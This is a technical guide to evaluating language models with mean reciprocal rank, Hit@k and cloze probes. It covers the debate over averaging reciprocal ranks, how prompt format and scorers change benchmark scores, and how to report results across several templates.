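For a left-to-right model such as GPT, the log-likelihood of a statement is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Masked models have no exact equivalent, so the evaluator hides each token in turn, records the log-probability the model gives it, and adds up the results. The simplest version of this method gives too high a score to words with several tokens, because "Togo", for example, is easy to complete when "To" is hidden but "go" is still visible. BEAR therefore also hides the later tokens of a word while the model predicts an earlier one.

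This method accepts answers of any length and tests masked and left-to-right models on the same questions. The main dataset has 7,731 questions, with answers balanced so that no single answer dominates a relation, and the researchers released their code as LM-Pub-Quiz. The method takes more computation than filling a single blank, since a masked model needs about one run per token for every statement. The results also depend on which wrong answers are listed. Wiland and colleagues report only how often the correct statement ranks first, but MRR could be computed from the same rankings. It should be compared with the MRR expected by chance, which is higher for a short list.

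Ranking whole statements is better for comparing models with different tokenizers. A single blank is enough for comparing versions of one model, or models that share a tokenizer.

### Pseudocode for a single blank

This version compares token IDs, so differences in case or leading spaces matter. It removes other correct answers before ranking, gives the correct token the middle rank in any tie, scores an item 0 if that token falls outside the top k, and averages the scores over all items. Setting k to the number of candidates gives the full MRR. To compare several models, the evaluator first limits the items and candidates to words that every model encodes as a single token.

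```
marks = []
excluded = 0

for each item:
    full = tokenise(sentence with the answer filled in)
    answer = the token numbers in full that cover the answer
    if answer is not exactly one token, or is not in candidates:
        excluded = excluded + 1
        go to the next item

    scores = logits at the blank, in full precision
    if any candidate's score is not a finite number:
        stop with an error

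    pool   = candidates without the item's other correct answers
    higher = how many tokens in pool score above the answer
    tied   = how many other tokens in pool score the same
    rank   = 1 + higher + tied / 2

    if rank <= k: add 1 / rank to marks
    otherwise:    add 0 to marks

if marks is empty: stop with an error
MRR = sum(marks) / length(marks)
report MRR, k, number of candidates, length(marks), excluded
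```

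## How to read a mean reciprocal rank

Very different results can produce the same MRR. Each row of this table describes a model tested on 100 cloze prompts, and all three models have an MRR of 0.50.

| Where the correct tokens rank | MRR | Hit@1 | Hit@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 at rank 2 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 25 at rank 1 and 75 at rank 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 50 at rank 1 and 50 missing from the list | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

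If a program uses only the top guess, the first model is always wrong and the third is right half the time. If a person picks the answer from a list of ten guesses, the first model's list always includes it, while the third model's list includes it only half the time.

### How much each rank is worth

Moving the correct token from rank r to rank r + 1 lowers its reciprocal rank by 1 / (r × (r + 1)), and this decrease shrinks quickly as r grows.

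| Change in rank | Loss in reciprocal rank |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.167 |
| 3 to 4 | 0.083 |
| 10 to 11 | 0.009 |
| 100 to 101 | 0.0001 |

On 100 prompts, MRR rises by 0.01 if the correct token moves from rank 2 to rank 1 on two of them. It rises by about the same amount if the correct token moves from rank 10 to rank 9 on all 100.

The same step sizes connect MRR to the hit rates. When the ranking covers the full vocabulary, MRR is a weighted average of every Hit@k:

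MRR = 1/2 × Hit@1 + 1/6 × Hit@2 + 1/12 × Hit@3 + 1/20 × Hit@4 + …

Hit@1 has half the total weight in MRR, and all the hit rates from Hit@10 onwards together have a tenth. A model that moves many correct tokens from rank 5,000 to rank 50 has learned something, but its MRR will barely change.

Percentage gains in MRR can mislead. In *Some Common Mistakes In IR Evaluation, And How They Can Be Avoided*, a critique of information retrieval (the study of search systems), Fuhr (2017) advises researchers to compare averages by their absolute difference. Suppose a new model moves one correct token from rank 1 to rank 2 and another from rank 10 to rank 5. The first reciprocal rank halves and the second doubles, so the average of the two percentage changes is +25%. But MRR falls from 0.55 to 0.35, a drop of 36%.

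Fuhr also objects to reporting many decimal places, and suggests that one more success or failure should affect at most the last digit shown. On 100 prompts, moving a single token from missing to rank 1 changes MRR by 0.01, so two decimals are enough.

### Why 1/MRR isn't the average rank

It is tempting to read an MRR of 0.5 as "rank 2 on average". But 1/MRR is the harmonic mean of the ranks, which is never higher than the ordinary mean and is usually much lower:

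harmonic mean rank = number of items / sum of (1 / rank) = 1 / MRR

For the ranks 1, 2, 4 and 50, MRR is 0.4425, the harmonic mean rank is 2.26, the ordinary mean is 14.25 and the median is 3. If the last token fell from rank 50 to rank 5,000, the harmonic mean would rise only to 2.29, while the ordinary mean would rise to about 1,252.

MRR is insensitive to very bad ranks, which is useful when a few prompts are broken but a drawback when the bad ranks are real failures. A near miss at rank 50 scores almost the same as a token to which the model assigns almost no probability.

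### What a model would score without reading the prompt

The lowest useful baseline is a random ranking. For a large vocabulary of V tokens, its expected MRR is close to (ln V + 0.58) / V, which gives 0.0002 for LakotaBERT's 52,000 tokens.

Almost any trained model beats chance over a full vocabulary, so the comparison isn't very informative. Even with only 454 candidates, where chance is 0.015, a method that scored 0.03 in Puri and colleagues' test was twice as good as chance but still nearly useless.

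A harder baseline ranks the answers by how often each one is correct and uses that same ranking for every item. If p₁ is the share of items with the most common answer, p₂ the share with the second most common, and so on, then:

frequency baseline = p₁ + p₂ / 2 + p₃ / 3 + …

If three answers are correct 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, ranking them in that order for every prompt gives a baseline MRR of 0.5 + 0.15 + 0.067 = 0.717. No other fixed ranking scores higher, because putting a rarer answer above a more common one lowers the sum. A model's MRR is therefore evidence that it uses the prompt's subject only if it exceeds 0.717. This comparison matters for masked models because some prompts bias them towards frequent answers.

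In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) report both baselines. They had a language model label each paragraph of other models' reasoning with one of eight roles, such as planner or verifier. They then used the reasoning models' internal activations to rank the eight roles, and measured how high the labelled role ranked.

| Model | MRR, ranking by activations | MRR, frequency ranking | Difference |
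|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.54 | 0.49 | +0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.51 | 0.50 | +0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 0.47 | 0.51 | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.35 | 0.59 | −0.24 |

Activations scored above the 0.34 expected from a random ranking for all four models, but they scored above the frequency ranking for only two, and only slightly. In the best case, Phi-4-reasoning, they closed about a tenth of the gap between the frequency baseline and a perfect score: (0.54 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.10.

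A ranking that scores below the frequency baseline may still contain some information about the item but order the answers badly overall. Herrmann and colleagues also point out that one paragraph can involve several kinds of reasoning, in which case a single label understates the agreement.

They took the label frequencies from the same paragraphs they scored. This makes little difference with eight labels and thousands of responses, but it can inflate the baseline on a small cloze test with many rare answers. If 100 prompts have 100 different answers, a list of those answers in any order has a mean reciprocal rank of 0.052. That is about 240 times the score of a random ranking of 52,000 tokens, only because the list excludes every word that is never an answer. Taking the frequencies from separate data avoids this.

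### Checking whether published scores fit together

Three inequalities must hold whenever Hit@1, Hit@k and MRR come from the same rankings of the same items:

- **Hit@1 ≤ MRR.** Items at rank 1 contribute exactly Hit@1 to the average, and the other items can't contribute less than zero.
- **Hit@1 ≤ Hit@k.** A token at rank 1 is also in the top k.
- **MRR ≤ Hit@k + (1 − Hit@k) / (k + 1).** An item in the top k contributes at most 1. An item outside it has rank k + 1 at best, so it contributes at most 1 / (k + 1).

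If the scorer gives zero to every token outside the top k, the last term disappears and MRR@k can't exceed Hit@k. If Hit@1 is available too, the upper limit gets tighter, because items in the top k but not at rank 1 contribute at most 1/2 each:

MRR ≤ Hit@1 + (Hit@k − Hit@1) / 2 + (1 − Hit@k) / (k + 1)

The checks need an allowance for rounding, since a printed 0.51 can stand for anything from 0.505 to 0.515.

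The results table in Parankusham and colleagues' LakotaBERT paper violates these inequalities. The last column below shows the highest MRR that the third inequality allows for each Hit@10.

| Model | Accuracy | MRR | Hit@10 | Highest possible MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 50.69% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| RoBERTa | 61.15% | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Multilingual BERT | 54.42% | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
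| LakotaBERT | 51.48% | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

Accuracy is Hit@1, so LakotaBERT supposedly ranks the correct token first 51% of the time but in the top ten only 31% of the time, which is impossible for a single set of rankings. All four rows have the same problem, and all four MRRs are well above the limit.

For BERT and multilingual BERT, MRR is also below accuracy by more than rounding can explain. LakotaBERT's MRR of 0.51 is compatible with its accuracy only if the 48.5% of tokens it didn't rank first added less than 0.0003 to the average.

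The paper doesn't explain these conflicts. Several things could have caused them:

- The scores may cover different items. The paper's formula for accuracy divides by the number of masked positions, while the formulas for MRR and Hit@10 divide by N, which it doesn't define.
- The scores may use different matching rules. If the code compared token numbers for accuracy and strings for Hit@10, leading spaces could have turned correct guesses into misses.
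- The code may have computed MRR from a list of one guess, which would make it equal to accuracy.
- Someone may have copied figures into the wrong place. The running text gives MRRs of 0.50 for BERT, 0.61 for RoBERTa and 0.54 for multilingual BERT, which are the values in the table's F1 column. Swapping F1 and MRR for those three models would make the table agree with the text, though Hit@10 would still be impossible.

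The published figures don't show which of these happened, and more than one may have. The conflict affects how the models compare, because LakotaBERT ranks third of four by accuracy but first by Hit@10. Until someone reruns the evaluation, neither ranking is a safe basis for choosing a model.

### The dispute over averaging

Information retrieval researchers disagree about whether to average reciprocal ranks. TREC's *Reciprocal Rank*, a summary of the score's properties, says that it "averages well" and gracefully handles questions that have no correct answer. It also notes that each question has only six possible scores: 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 0.

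Fuhr's first rule is not to compute MRR. In his example, system A finds the first correct result at ranks 1, 2 and 4 on three queries, and system B finds it at rank 2 each time. A has the higher MRR (0.58 versus 0.50), but B has the better mean rank (2 versus 2.33).

Fuhr's deeper objection is that reciprocal rank is only an ordinal scale, so taking its median is allowed but taking its mean is not. On an ordinal scale, such as places in a race, only the order has meaning. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere. With reciprocal rank, the difference in score between ranks 1 and 2 is the same as between rank 2 and never finding the answer. Since medians would produce many ties, Fuhr recommends the mean rank.

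Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022) report in *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* that Sakai, in a 2020 reply, objected to the prescriptive tone of Fuhr's paper and defended averaging reciprocal ranks as legitimate.

Ferrante and colleagues base their own position on measurement theory. They require conclusions to stay true when the scale is converted to another equally valid one. For example, if Paris is colder than Rome on average in Celsius, it is also colder on average in Fahrenheit. On an ordinal scale, any conversion that keeps the order is equally valid, and a comparison of means may no longer hold after the conversion.

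Suppose one model ranks the correct tokens 1, 10 and 10, and another ranks them 3, 3 and 3. Taking the square root of each reciprocal rank keeps the order of the ranks but reverses the result:

| Score | Ranks 1, 10, 10 | Ranks 3, 3, 3 | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRR | 0.40 | 0.33 | First |
| Mean square root of reciprocal rank | 0.54 | 0.58 | Second |
| Mean rank | 7 | 3 | Second |
| Median rank | 10 | 3 | Second |
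| Hit@1 | 0.33 | 0.00 | First |
| Hit@3 | 0.33 | 1.00 | Second |

Ferrante and colleagues propose to "intervalize" such scores. The evaluator sorts all possible outcomes by score and replaces each score with its position in that order, which makes the steps between adjacent scores equal. For a masked model with one correct token per item and a full ranking, this turns reciprocal ranks back into ranks, so it gives the same comparison as Fuhr's mean rank.

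Mean rank, which counts every step in rank equally, can produce odd results too. A model that ranks 99 of 100 correct tokens first and the last one 30,000th has a mean rank of about 301. A model that ranks every correct token 300th has a slightly better mean rank of 300, though it never ranks a correct token in the top ten.

Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, rejects the demand for equal steps. His main example is a university that pays its four ranks of professor $700, $750, $850 and $1,000 a week. The ranks are ordinal and the steps between the salaries are unequal, but the salaries can still be averaged because they are amounts in dollars. If ten professors cost $8,250 a week, their average salary is $825.

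In Moffat's view, the same reasoning applies to any score whose values have an outside justification. Reciprocal rank is right for users who value a correct result at rank 1 twice as much as one at rank 2, three times as much as one at rank 3, and so on. For those users, he argues, replacing the values with equally spaced ones would distort the measurement.

Ferrante and colleagues reply that a good reason for choosing certain numbers doesn't give those numbers the properties of an interval scale. They insist that equal spacing is part of the definition, for the salaries as well as the reciprocal ranks. They also say that intervalizing is meant only to preserve a score's order while making means permissible, not to make its assumptions about users more defensible.

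The argument had practical consequences for researchers. Moffat (2023), in *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data*, reports that senior reviewers for ECIR 2023, an information retrieval conference, received guidelines that described reciprocal rank as "difficult to interpret as interval scale". He also describes asking Ferro about eight scores that average 0.5. Once the question stated that the scores came from applying a scoring rule to search results, Ferro replied that averaging them was not permissible.

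Moffat has the stronger argument about salaries, because the university really does pay $8,250 and dividing it by ten is harmless. But his defence of MRR holds only if there is a user for whom rank 1 is worth twice as much as rank 2, and a cloze test of a model's knowledge usually has no such user. An evaluator who averages reciprocal ranks on such a test is choosing how much near misses count, and should be able to defend that choice.

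In many comparisons, the choice of score doesn't change which model comes out ahead. If one model's Hit@k is at least as high as the other's at every k, its average is at least as good under any score that never improves as the rank gets worse, including MRR, mean rank and the square-root version. The choice matters when the hit rates cross, as they do in the table, where the first model leads at Hit@1 and the second at Hit@3. Plotting Hit@k against k for both models shows whether the curves cross.

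### When another score is more useful

Hit@1 is the better choice when only the top guess counts, for example when a program fills in the blank automatically. It is also easier to explain, since a Hit@1 of 0.40 means the model got 40% of the items right.

Hit@k suits a task where a person or another program receives k candidates and can pick the right one from any position. The task should determine k. If a keyboard shows three suggestions, Hit@3 measures how often the right word is visible, while Hit@10 also counts words that the user never sees.

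MRR is useful when higher positions are better but lower ones still have some value, as in a list that people read from the top. It is less useful for comparing strong models. *Best-Case Retrieval Evaluation* (Diaz, 2023) cites evidence that reciprocal rank is brittle at telling systems apart, especially when the systems are already very good. If two models both rank the correct token first on the same 95 of 100 items, any difference in their MRR comes from the other five.

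Reciprocal rank does not measure how far ahead the correct token is. A model earns a reciprocal rank of 1 whether it gives the correct token a probability of 0.90 or gives it 0.020 and the runner-up 0.019. Puri and colleagues tested methods for matching concepts to a model's internal features. One method had an MRR of 0.80 but gave the correct feature an average probability of only 0.05. The best method had an MRR of 0.97 and an average probability of 0.92.

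The probability of the correct token is therefore more informative when a later step uses the model's confidence, or when the evaluator wants to detect small changes during training that don't alter the ranking. The evaluator can average the probabilities or their logarithms, but averaging the logarithms penalises confident errors more heavily. For example, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 have the same average as 0.99 and 0.01, but the average natural logarithm is −0.69 for the first pair and −2.31 for the second.

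Probabilities are harder to compare between models with different vocabularies, because each model divides its probability among a different set of tokens. They also depend on how much probability a model puts on its top guesses, so two models with identical rankings can have very different average probabilities.

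## How prompt format moves both scores

Rewording a prompt can change a benchmark score by making the fact easier or harder for the model to retrieve, which may change its answer. It can also lead the model to give the same answer in a form that the scorer treats differently.

The table shows the second effect for the question "What is the longest river in France?", with "Loire" as the reference answer. One model's answer is the Loire, and the other's is the Seine.

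| Instruction | Output | Exact match | Substring match |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | "Loire" | 1 | 1 |
| A sentence | "The longest river in France is the Loire." | 0 | 1 |
| Step by step | "The Loire is longer than the Seine and the Rhône, so it's the Loire." | 0 | 1 |
| One word | "Seine" | 0 | 0 |
| A sentence | "The longest river in France is the Seine." | 0 | 0 |
| Step by step | "The main rivers are the Loire, the Seine and the Rhône. The longest is the Seine." | 0 | 1 |

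Changing the prompt format can change both scores even when the model's final answers stay the same. Exact match marks a correct answer wrong if the model puts it in a sentence, and substring match marks a wrong answer correct if the reply mentions the reference answer, for example in a list of rivers the model considered. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly under every instruction, and its step-by-step replies mention the reference answer in 10 of the 40 cases it gets wrong. Switching from one-word to step-by-step replies would lower its exact-match score from 60% to 0% and raise its substring score from 60% to 70%.

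Step-by-step prompts can also improve the answers themselves. A model that answers "Seine" when asked directly may answer "Loire" after comparing lengths, which raises its substring score from 0 to 1. The score rises by the same amount for a model that mentions the Loire while comparing lengths but still answers "Seine". To tell the two apart, an evaluator has to score only a marked final answer or have someone grade the outputs by meaning.

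Many prompt changes affect both the correctness of a model's answers and their form. When Kamalloo and colleagues added 64 worked examples to InstructGPT's prompt, its exact-match score rose by 21.3 points but its human-graded score rose by only 4.4, so about four fifths of the apparent gain came from the form of the answers.

*Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) reports that certain kinds of rewording, such as changes in word form, improve many models' results even after controlling for prompt length, variety of vocabulary and closeness to the training data. Those controls make it less likely that the gains come from longer or more familiar prompts, but controls on the prompt alone can't show whether the answers got better or only became easier to score.

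Changing the type of question alters a prompt more than rewording it does. In *EduArt* (2026), an art history benchmark, models that score above 94% on multiple choice can fall below 25% when they have to complete a text themselves. The two formats are different tasks, so averaging their scores as if they came from templates for one task would make little sense.

### Early results on layout and paraphrase

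Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the format of prompts: capitalization, spacing, line breaks, option numbering, and the punctuation after labels such as "Passage" and "Answer". They tried ten random formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using LLaMA-2 and Falcon models with one or five solved examples in the prompt. The median gap between a task's best and worst formats was 7.5 accuracy points, and the largest was 76.

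For those figures, the scorer took the valid option to which the model assigned the highest probability, so a model couldn't lose points for phrasing its answer oddly. When the researchers instead compared the start of the written output with the reference answer, the median gap grew to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. Part of the increase probably comes from outputs that matched none of the valid options.

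One pair of layouts, for a stereotype-classification task, appears in the paper's examples for both scorers. The layouts differ in whether a colon follows "passage" and "answer". Accuracy judged by option probabilities was 4.3% with the colons and 82.6% without them, while accuracy judged by the written output was 61.2% with them and 33.2% without. The examples don't name the model behind each row, so a change of model could explain some of the reversal. If the model was the same, which layout scored higher depended on the scorer.

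Layout also sometimes changed which model scored higher. In 14% of cases where LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points under one layout, it trailed by at least two points under another.

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models on reworded task instructions. For 25 tasks, they had GPT-3.5-Turbo write paraphrases and removed the faulty ones by hand, which left roughly 175 to 240 per task. For another 14 tasks, they used paraphrases written by people. They scored about 6.5 million outputs, using exact match on two of the three benchmarks. On 15 of the 25 tasks, at least one pair of valid paraphrases produced mostly opposite rankings of the models.

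Punctuation alone changed accuracy. Adding a full stop to "Write a word that lacks the letter…" raised Alpaca-13B's accuracy from 4% to 42%. Adding one to the same prompt with "omits" in place of "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-XL's accuracy from 77% to 54%. Mizrahi and colleagues picked these examples because the changes were large. The accuracies they list for this task are all multiples of 1/26, which suggests one test item per letter of the alphabet. Alpaca's correct answers therefore probably rose from 1 to 11.

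### The same outputs under a model judge

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked how much of the sensitivity to prompt format comes from the scorer. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each, using greedy decoding. Four models had open weights (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Ministral 8B), and three were proprietary (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). They scored the outputs with conventional rules where these existed, and also had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge each output against the reference answer.

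The largest change was for Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Under the rule-based scorer, its accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the 12 templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Under the judge, its mean accuracy was 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.005.

Hua and colleagues also measured whether different templates ranked the models in the same order. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, where 1 means identical rankings.

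| Benchmark | Rule-based scorer | Models compared | Rules | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Likelihood of each option | Four open | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | Likelihood of each option | Four open | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | Likelihood of each option | Four open | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | Token F1 | Llama 3.1 and three proprietary | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | Extraction and algebraic comparison | All seven | 0.96 | 0.96 |
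| SimpleQA | None | All seven | – | 0.81 |

The paper's running text gives 0.40 instead of 0.59 for NarrativeQA with rule-based scoring, but the judge made the rankings more stable by either figure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, agreement between rankings of the four open models was still only 0.50. It rises to 0.90 with all seven models, probably because the stronger proprietary models are easy to tell apart from the small open ones.

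Gemma's worst score, 0.25, is the accuracy expected from random guessing among four options. Four of the 12 templates number the options instead of lettering them, and comparing the likelihoods of "A" to "D" would give no useful information about the answer of a model about to write "2". If those four templates scored 0.25 and the other eight averaged 0.85 with little variation, the standard deviation would be 0.28, as observed. A few mismatched templates could therefore produce the whole effect, though this is only a guess at the cause.

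On MATH, the rule-based scorer was as stable as the judge. It extracts the final answer from a marked box, simplifies it with algebra software and checks whether it equals the reference. The prompts contained worked examples, which probably showed the models where to put the answer. A string or symbol rule can therefore be stable if the evaluator controls the answer format and the rule accepts equivalent answers.

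To check the judge, three students graded 600 answers per benchmark, covering 50 questions under all 12 templates. Their majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's. For 73% of questions, the answer was either right under every template or wrong under every template. Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that templates hardly matter, but for the other 27%, at least one template changed whether the answer was right. On GPQA Diamond, that share was 48%. Changes in opposite directions can cancel in the average, so a benchmark score can stay stable while individual answers change.

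The study scored answers with option likelihoods, token F1 and answer extraction, but not substring match, and all 12 NarrativeQA templates asked for a short answer. Substring-match scores would probably vary less than exact-match scores when a prompt lengthens the answers, but substring match would give more false credit under templates that lead models to discuss several candidates. The size of both effects depends on the templates, so the token F1 figures don't apply to substring match.

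### Rewording the judge's prompt

Hua and colleagues varied the prompts for the models under test but kept one judging prompt per benchmark. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) varied the judging prompt. They gave 25 judges 880 items, each under two instructions with the same meaning, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They also repeated each instruction unchanged to measure how often a judge's answer changes under identical wording.

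| Judging task | Extra disagreement after rewording (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
| Decide whether a statement is true | 5.7 |
| Choose the better of two responses | 4.5 |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 |

These averages exclude judges that were too inconsistent on a task even with identical prompts. After accounting for the tendency of models from the same company to behave alike, only the first two effects clearly exceeded the 2 points that the researchers consider practically meaningful. On the true-or-false task, the extra disagreement was 14.0 points for Magistral Small and 1.6 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

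The true-or-false task is the closest to grading answers, but the judges had no reference answer and had to rely on their own knowledge. Comparing an answer with a stored reference is usually easier and may be less sensitive to wording. The result is compatible with Hua and colleagues' stable averages, since verdicts that change in opposite directions cancel out in the average.

The paper replaces an earlier version that Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew. In that version, one paraphrase reversed the meaning of the answer labels, which inflated the disagreement for every judge. Anyone who paraphrases a grading prompt should check that "yes" keeps its meaning.

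### Template wording for masked models

The wording of a prompt changes how a masked model ranks tokens. A change in style can't hide a correct token, because the model doesn't write a sentence around its answer. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives BERT's top predictions for three prompts about Microsoft's DirectX software. The table converts the paper's log-probabilities to probabilities.

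| Prompt | First | Second | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectX is developed by ____ | Intel, 0.35 | Microsoft, 0.11 | 0.5 |
| DirectX is created by ____ | Microsoft, 0.11 | Intel, 0.10 | 1 |
| ____ released the DirectX | Microsoft, 0.17 | They, 0.09 | 1 |

Changing "developed" to "created" doubles the reciprocal rank, even though the probability of "Microsoft" falls from 0.110 to 0.108. The rank improves only because "Intel" loses most of its probability. A new template can therefore raise MRR without making the right answer more likely.

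Jiang and colleagues looked for better prompts by extracting phrases from Wikipedia sentences that mention both parts of a fact, and by paraphrasing existing prompts through translation into German and back. They selected prompts on separate training facts and tested them on LAMA. Choosing one prompt per relation raised BERT-large's accuracy from 32.3% to 39.4%, and a weighted combination of prompts raised it to 43.9%. For BERT-base, the best combination raised accuracy from 31.1% to 39.6%.

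Some one-word edits raised accuracy substantially. Replacing "plays in" with "plays at" in the prompt for an athlete's position raised it by 23.2 points, and replacing "created" with "made" in the prompt for where something originated raised it by 10.8 points. The paper reports accuracy, not MRR, but each correct token that moves up to first place gains between 0.5 and almost 1 in reciprocal rank. If no other ranks changed, the 23.2-point gain would add between 0.116 and 0.232 to MRR.

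In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021), Elazar, Kassner and colleagues tested whether masked models give the same answer to different wordings. They wrote or collected 328 templates, such as "Homeland premiered on ____" and "Homeland originally aired on ____", for 38 relations. On the 31 relations where each subject has only one correct answer, BERT-large gave the same answer to two wordings 61.1% of the time.

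| What counts as knowing a fact | BERT-large |
|---|---|
| At least one wording gets it right | 65.7% |
| LAMA's original wording gets it right | 48.1% |
| Every wording gets it right | 29.5% |

The top and bottom rows differ by 36 points, with the same model and the same facts. Consistency doesn't imply knowledge, though. A baseline that always gives a relation's most common answer is perfectly consistent but right only 23.1% of the time.

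These results come from an easier test than ranking the full vocabulary, because Elazar and colleagues restricted the model's candidates to the answers that occur for each relation. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) keeps this restriction in a revised version of the dataset.

### The full stop and the spaces

Leaving out the full stop after a blank can change a masked model's predictions. Most sentences in ordinary text end with punctuation, so when the blank is the last thing in the input, as in "The capital of France is ____", the model may predict a full stop there. If ".", ";" and "!" take the first three places and "Paris" comes fourth, the item's reciprocal rank is 0.25. Adding a full stop after the blank makes punctuation a less likely prediction, and "Paris" may then rank first. Restricting the candidates to city names would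 also remove the punctuation marks, but it wouldn't undo other changes to the ranking.

Punctuation can affect more than the neighbouring word. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025), GPT-2 answered questions with parts of its internal state erased. When the erasure was in the later layers, GPT-2 still did well with only the information stored at full stops and question marks, and very badly without that information. The pattern was much weaker in Gemma and DeepSeek models. All three read text only from left to right, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be in BERT.

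Spaces matter when the tokenizer attaches them to the following word, as LakotaBERT's does. If the space before the blank is already a separate token in the prompt, the model may give a higher probability to the version of a word without a leading space, which moves the version with the space down the ranking. BERT's own tokenizer discards extra spaces, so adding or removing a space before the blank has no effect there.

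The size of the effect is better documented for text generators than for masked models. In Sclar and colleagues' examples, removing the space after the colons in "input::" and "output::" raised accuracy on one task from 41.8% to 61.6%. To measure it for a masked model, an evaluator can print each prompt's token IDs, check that only the intended tokens changed, and then compute MRR with and without the full stop.

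### Prompts that fit the answers

A higher score from a new template may only mean that the template suits the dataset. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) built a second dataset with the same 41 relations as LAMA, but with every answer to a relation occurring equally often. BERT-large's accuracy was 30.4% on LAMA and 16.5% on the new dataset. Its predictions barely reflected the new distribution of answers. The five most common correct answers per relation account for 8% of the facts in the new dataset, but BERT's five most common predictions account for 52% of its predictions.

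Part of the drop may reflect harder facts, since a balanced dataset contains more rare names. Cao and colleagues therefore also hid the subject, as in "____ was born in ____", and compared BERT's predictions for the second blank with those it made when the subject was included. The two correlated above 0.6 in more than half the relations, which means much of the answer came from the template.

In one of their examples, about the relation between people and the places where they worked, the prompt "x used to work in y" scored 11.0% on LAMA. The prompt "x was born in y" scored 40.3%, though it asks for a different fact. Without a subject, the second prompt's predictions matched the distribution of LAMA's answers much more closely than the first prompt's did.

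The citizenship templates have both this problem and a grammatical one. "x is y citizen" scored 0%, while "x returned to y" scored 43.6%. The first template needs an adjective such as "French", but the stored answer is a country such as "France". A model that correctly predicts the adjective would be marked wrong, so the original score was too low, but the replacement doesn't test citizenship either.

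Jiang and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their combined prompts raised BERT-large's accuracy by 11.6 points when every fact counted equally, but only by 5.0 points when every distinct answer counted equally. Under the second average, a template gains little by favouring common answers. Part of the difference may also be because they chose the prompt weights to improve results across facts.

Newer probes such as BEAR reduce the problem by balancing the answers. An evaluator who must use an unbalanced dataset can compute MRR for each template twice, once normally and once with the subject hidden. If "x was born in y" scores 0.45 with the subject and 0.40 without it, the subject's name adds only 0.05. Unlike the frequency baseline, this check shows how much each template contributes.

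### Reporting several templates

1. Write the templates before seeing any test results. Five to ten are enough to reveal large problems. Check that each asks for the same fact and that the stored answer fits it grammatically.
2. Keep the required answer format the same in every template, for example a name alone on the last line. Test "one word" against "step by step" as a separate comparison.
3. Run every model on every template and every item, with the same decoding settings.
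4. Compute the score for each template separately. Report the mean, the standard deviation, the lowest and highest scores, and the number of templates.
5. Read some outputs from the worst template, and have a person or a tested judge grade a sample from each template. If the automatic scores vary but these grades don't, fix the scorer or the answer format.

The benchmark's original instruction can be one of the templates, but it isn't neutral. For the four OpenAI models that Mizrahi and colleagues tested, the original instruction scored higher than the estimated average of the paraphrases in 72.5% of cases.

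This made-up example compares two models on five templates:

| Model | Scores (%) | Mean | Standard deviation | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71, 70, 68, 72, 39 | 64 | 14.1 | 72 |
| B | 66, 65, 67, 66, 66 | 66 | 0.7 | 67 |

Model B has the higher mean, but A wins on four of the five templates. A's score of 39 on the remaining template needs an explanation before anyone ranks the models. If A gave correct answers that the scorer missed, rescoring could put it ahead. If A misunderstood the instruction, the low score is a real failure that matters to users who might write similar instructions.

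The number of templates belongs in the report because adding templates can only widen the gap between best and worst. Sclar and colleagues expect the gap to grow by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks when the number of layouts rises from 10 to 20. If running every combination takes too much compute, the evaluator can draw a random template for each item and repeat the run several times. Mizrahi and colleagues did this 20 times per task for the OpenAI models. This method estimates the mean with less compute but doesn't show which template caused a low score.

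Choosing the best template on the test data inflates the reported score. If ten templates all have a true accuracy of 60% and each is tested on its own random set of 100 questions, the best of them will score about 67.5% on average, by luck alone. The inflation is smaller when all ten are tested on the same questions, because they tend to miss the same ones, but it doesn't disappear.

A developer who will use only one prompt can look for the best one and ignore the average. The developer should choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another. That score describes the model with that prompt and can be far from its typical score with other prompts. On a rhyming task in Mizrahi and colleagues' study, Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for first place at 74% with their best paraphrases of the prompt, but averaged 17% and 15% over all paraphrases.

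## How temperature and other decoding settings move both scores

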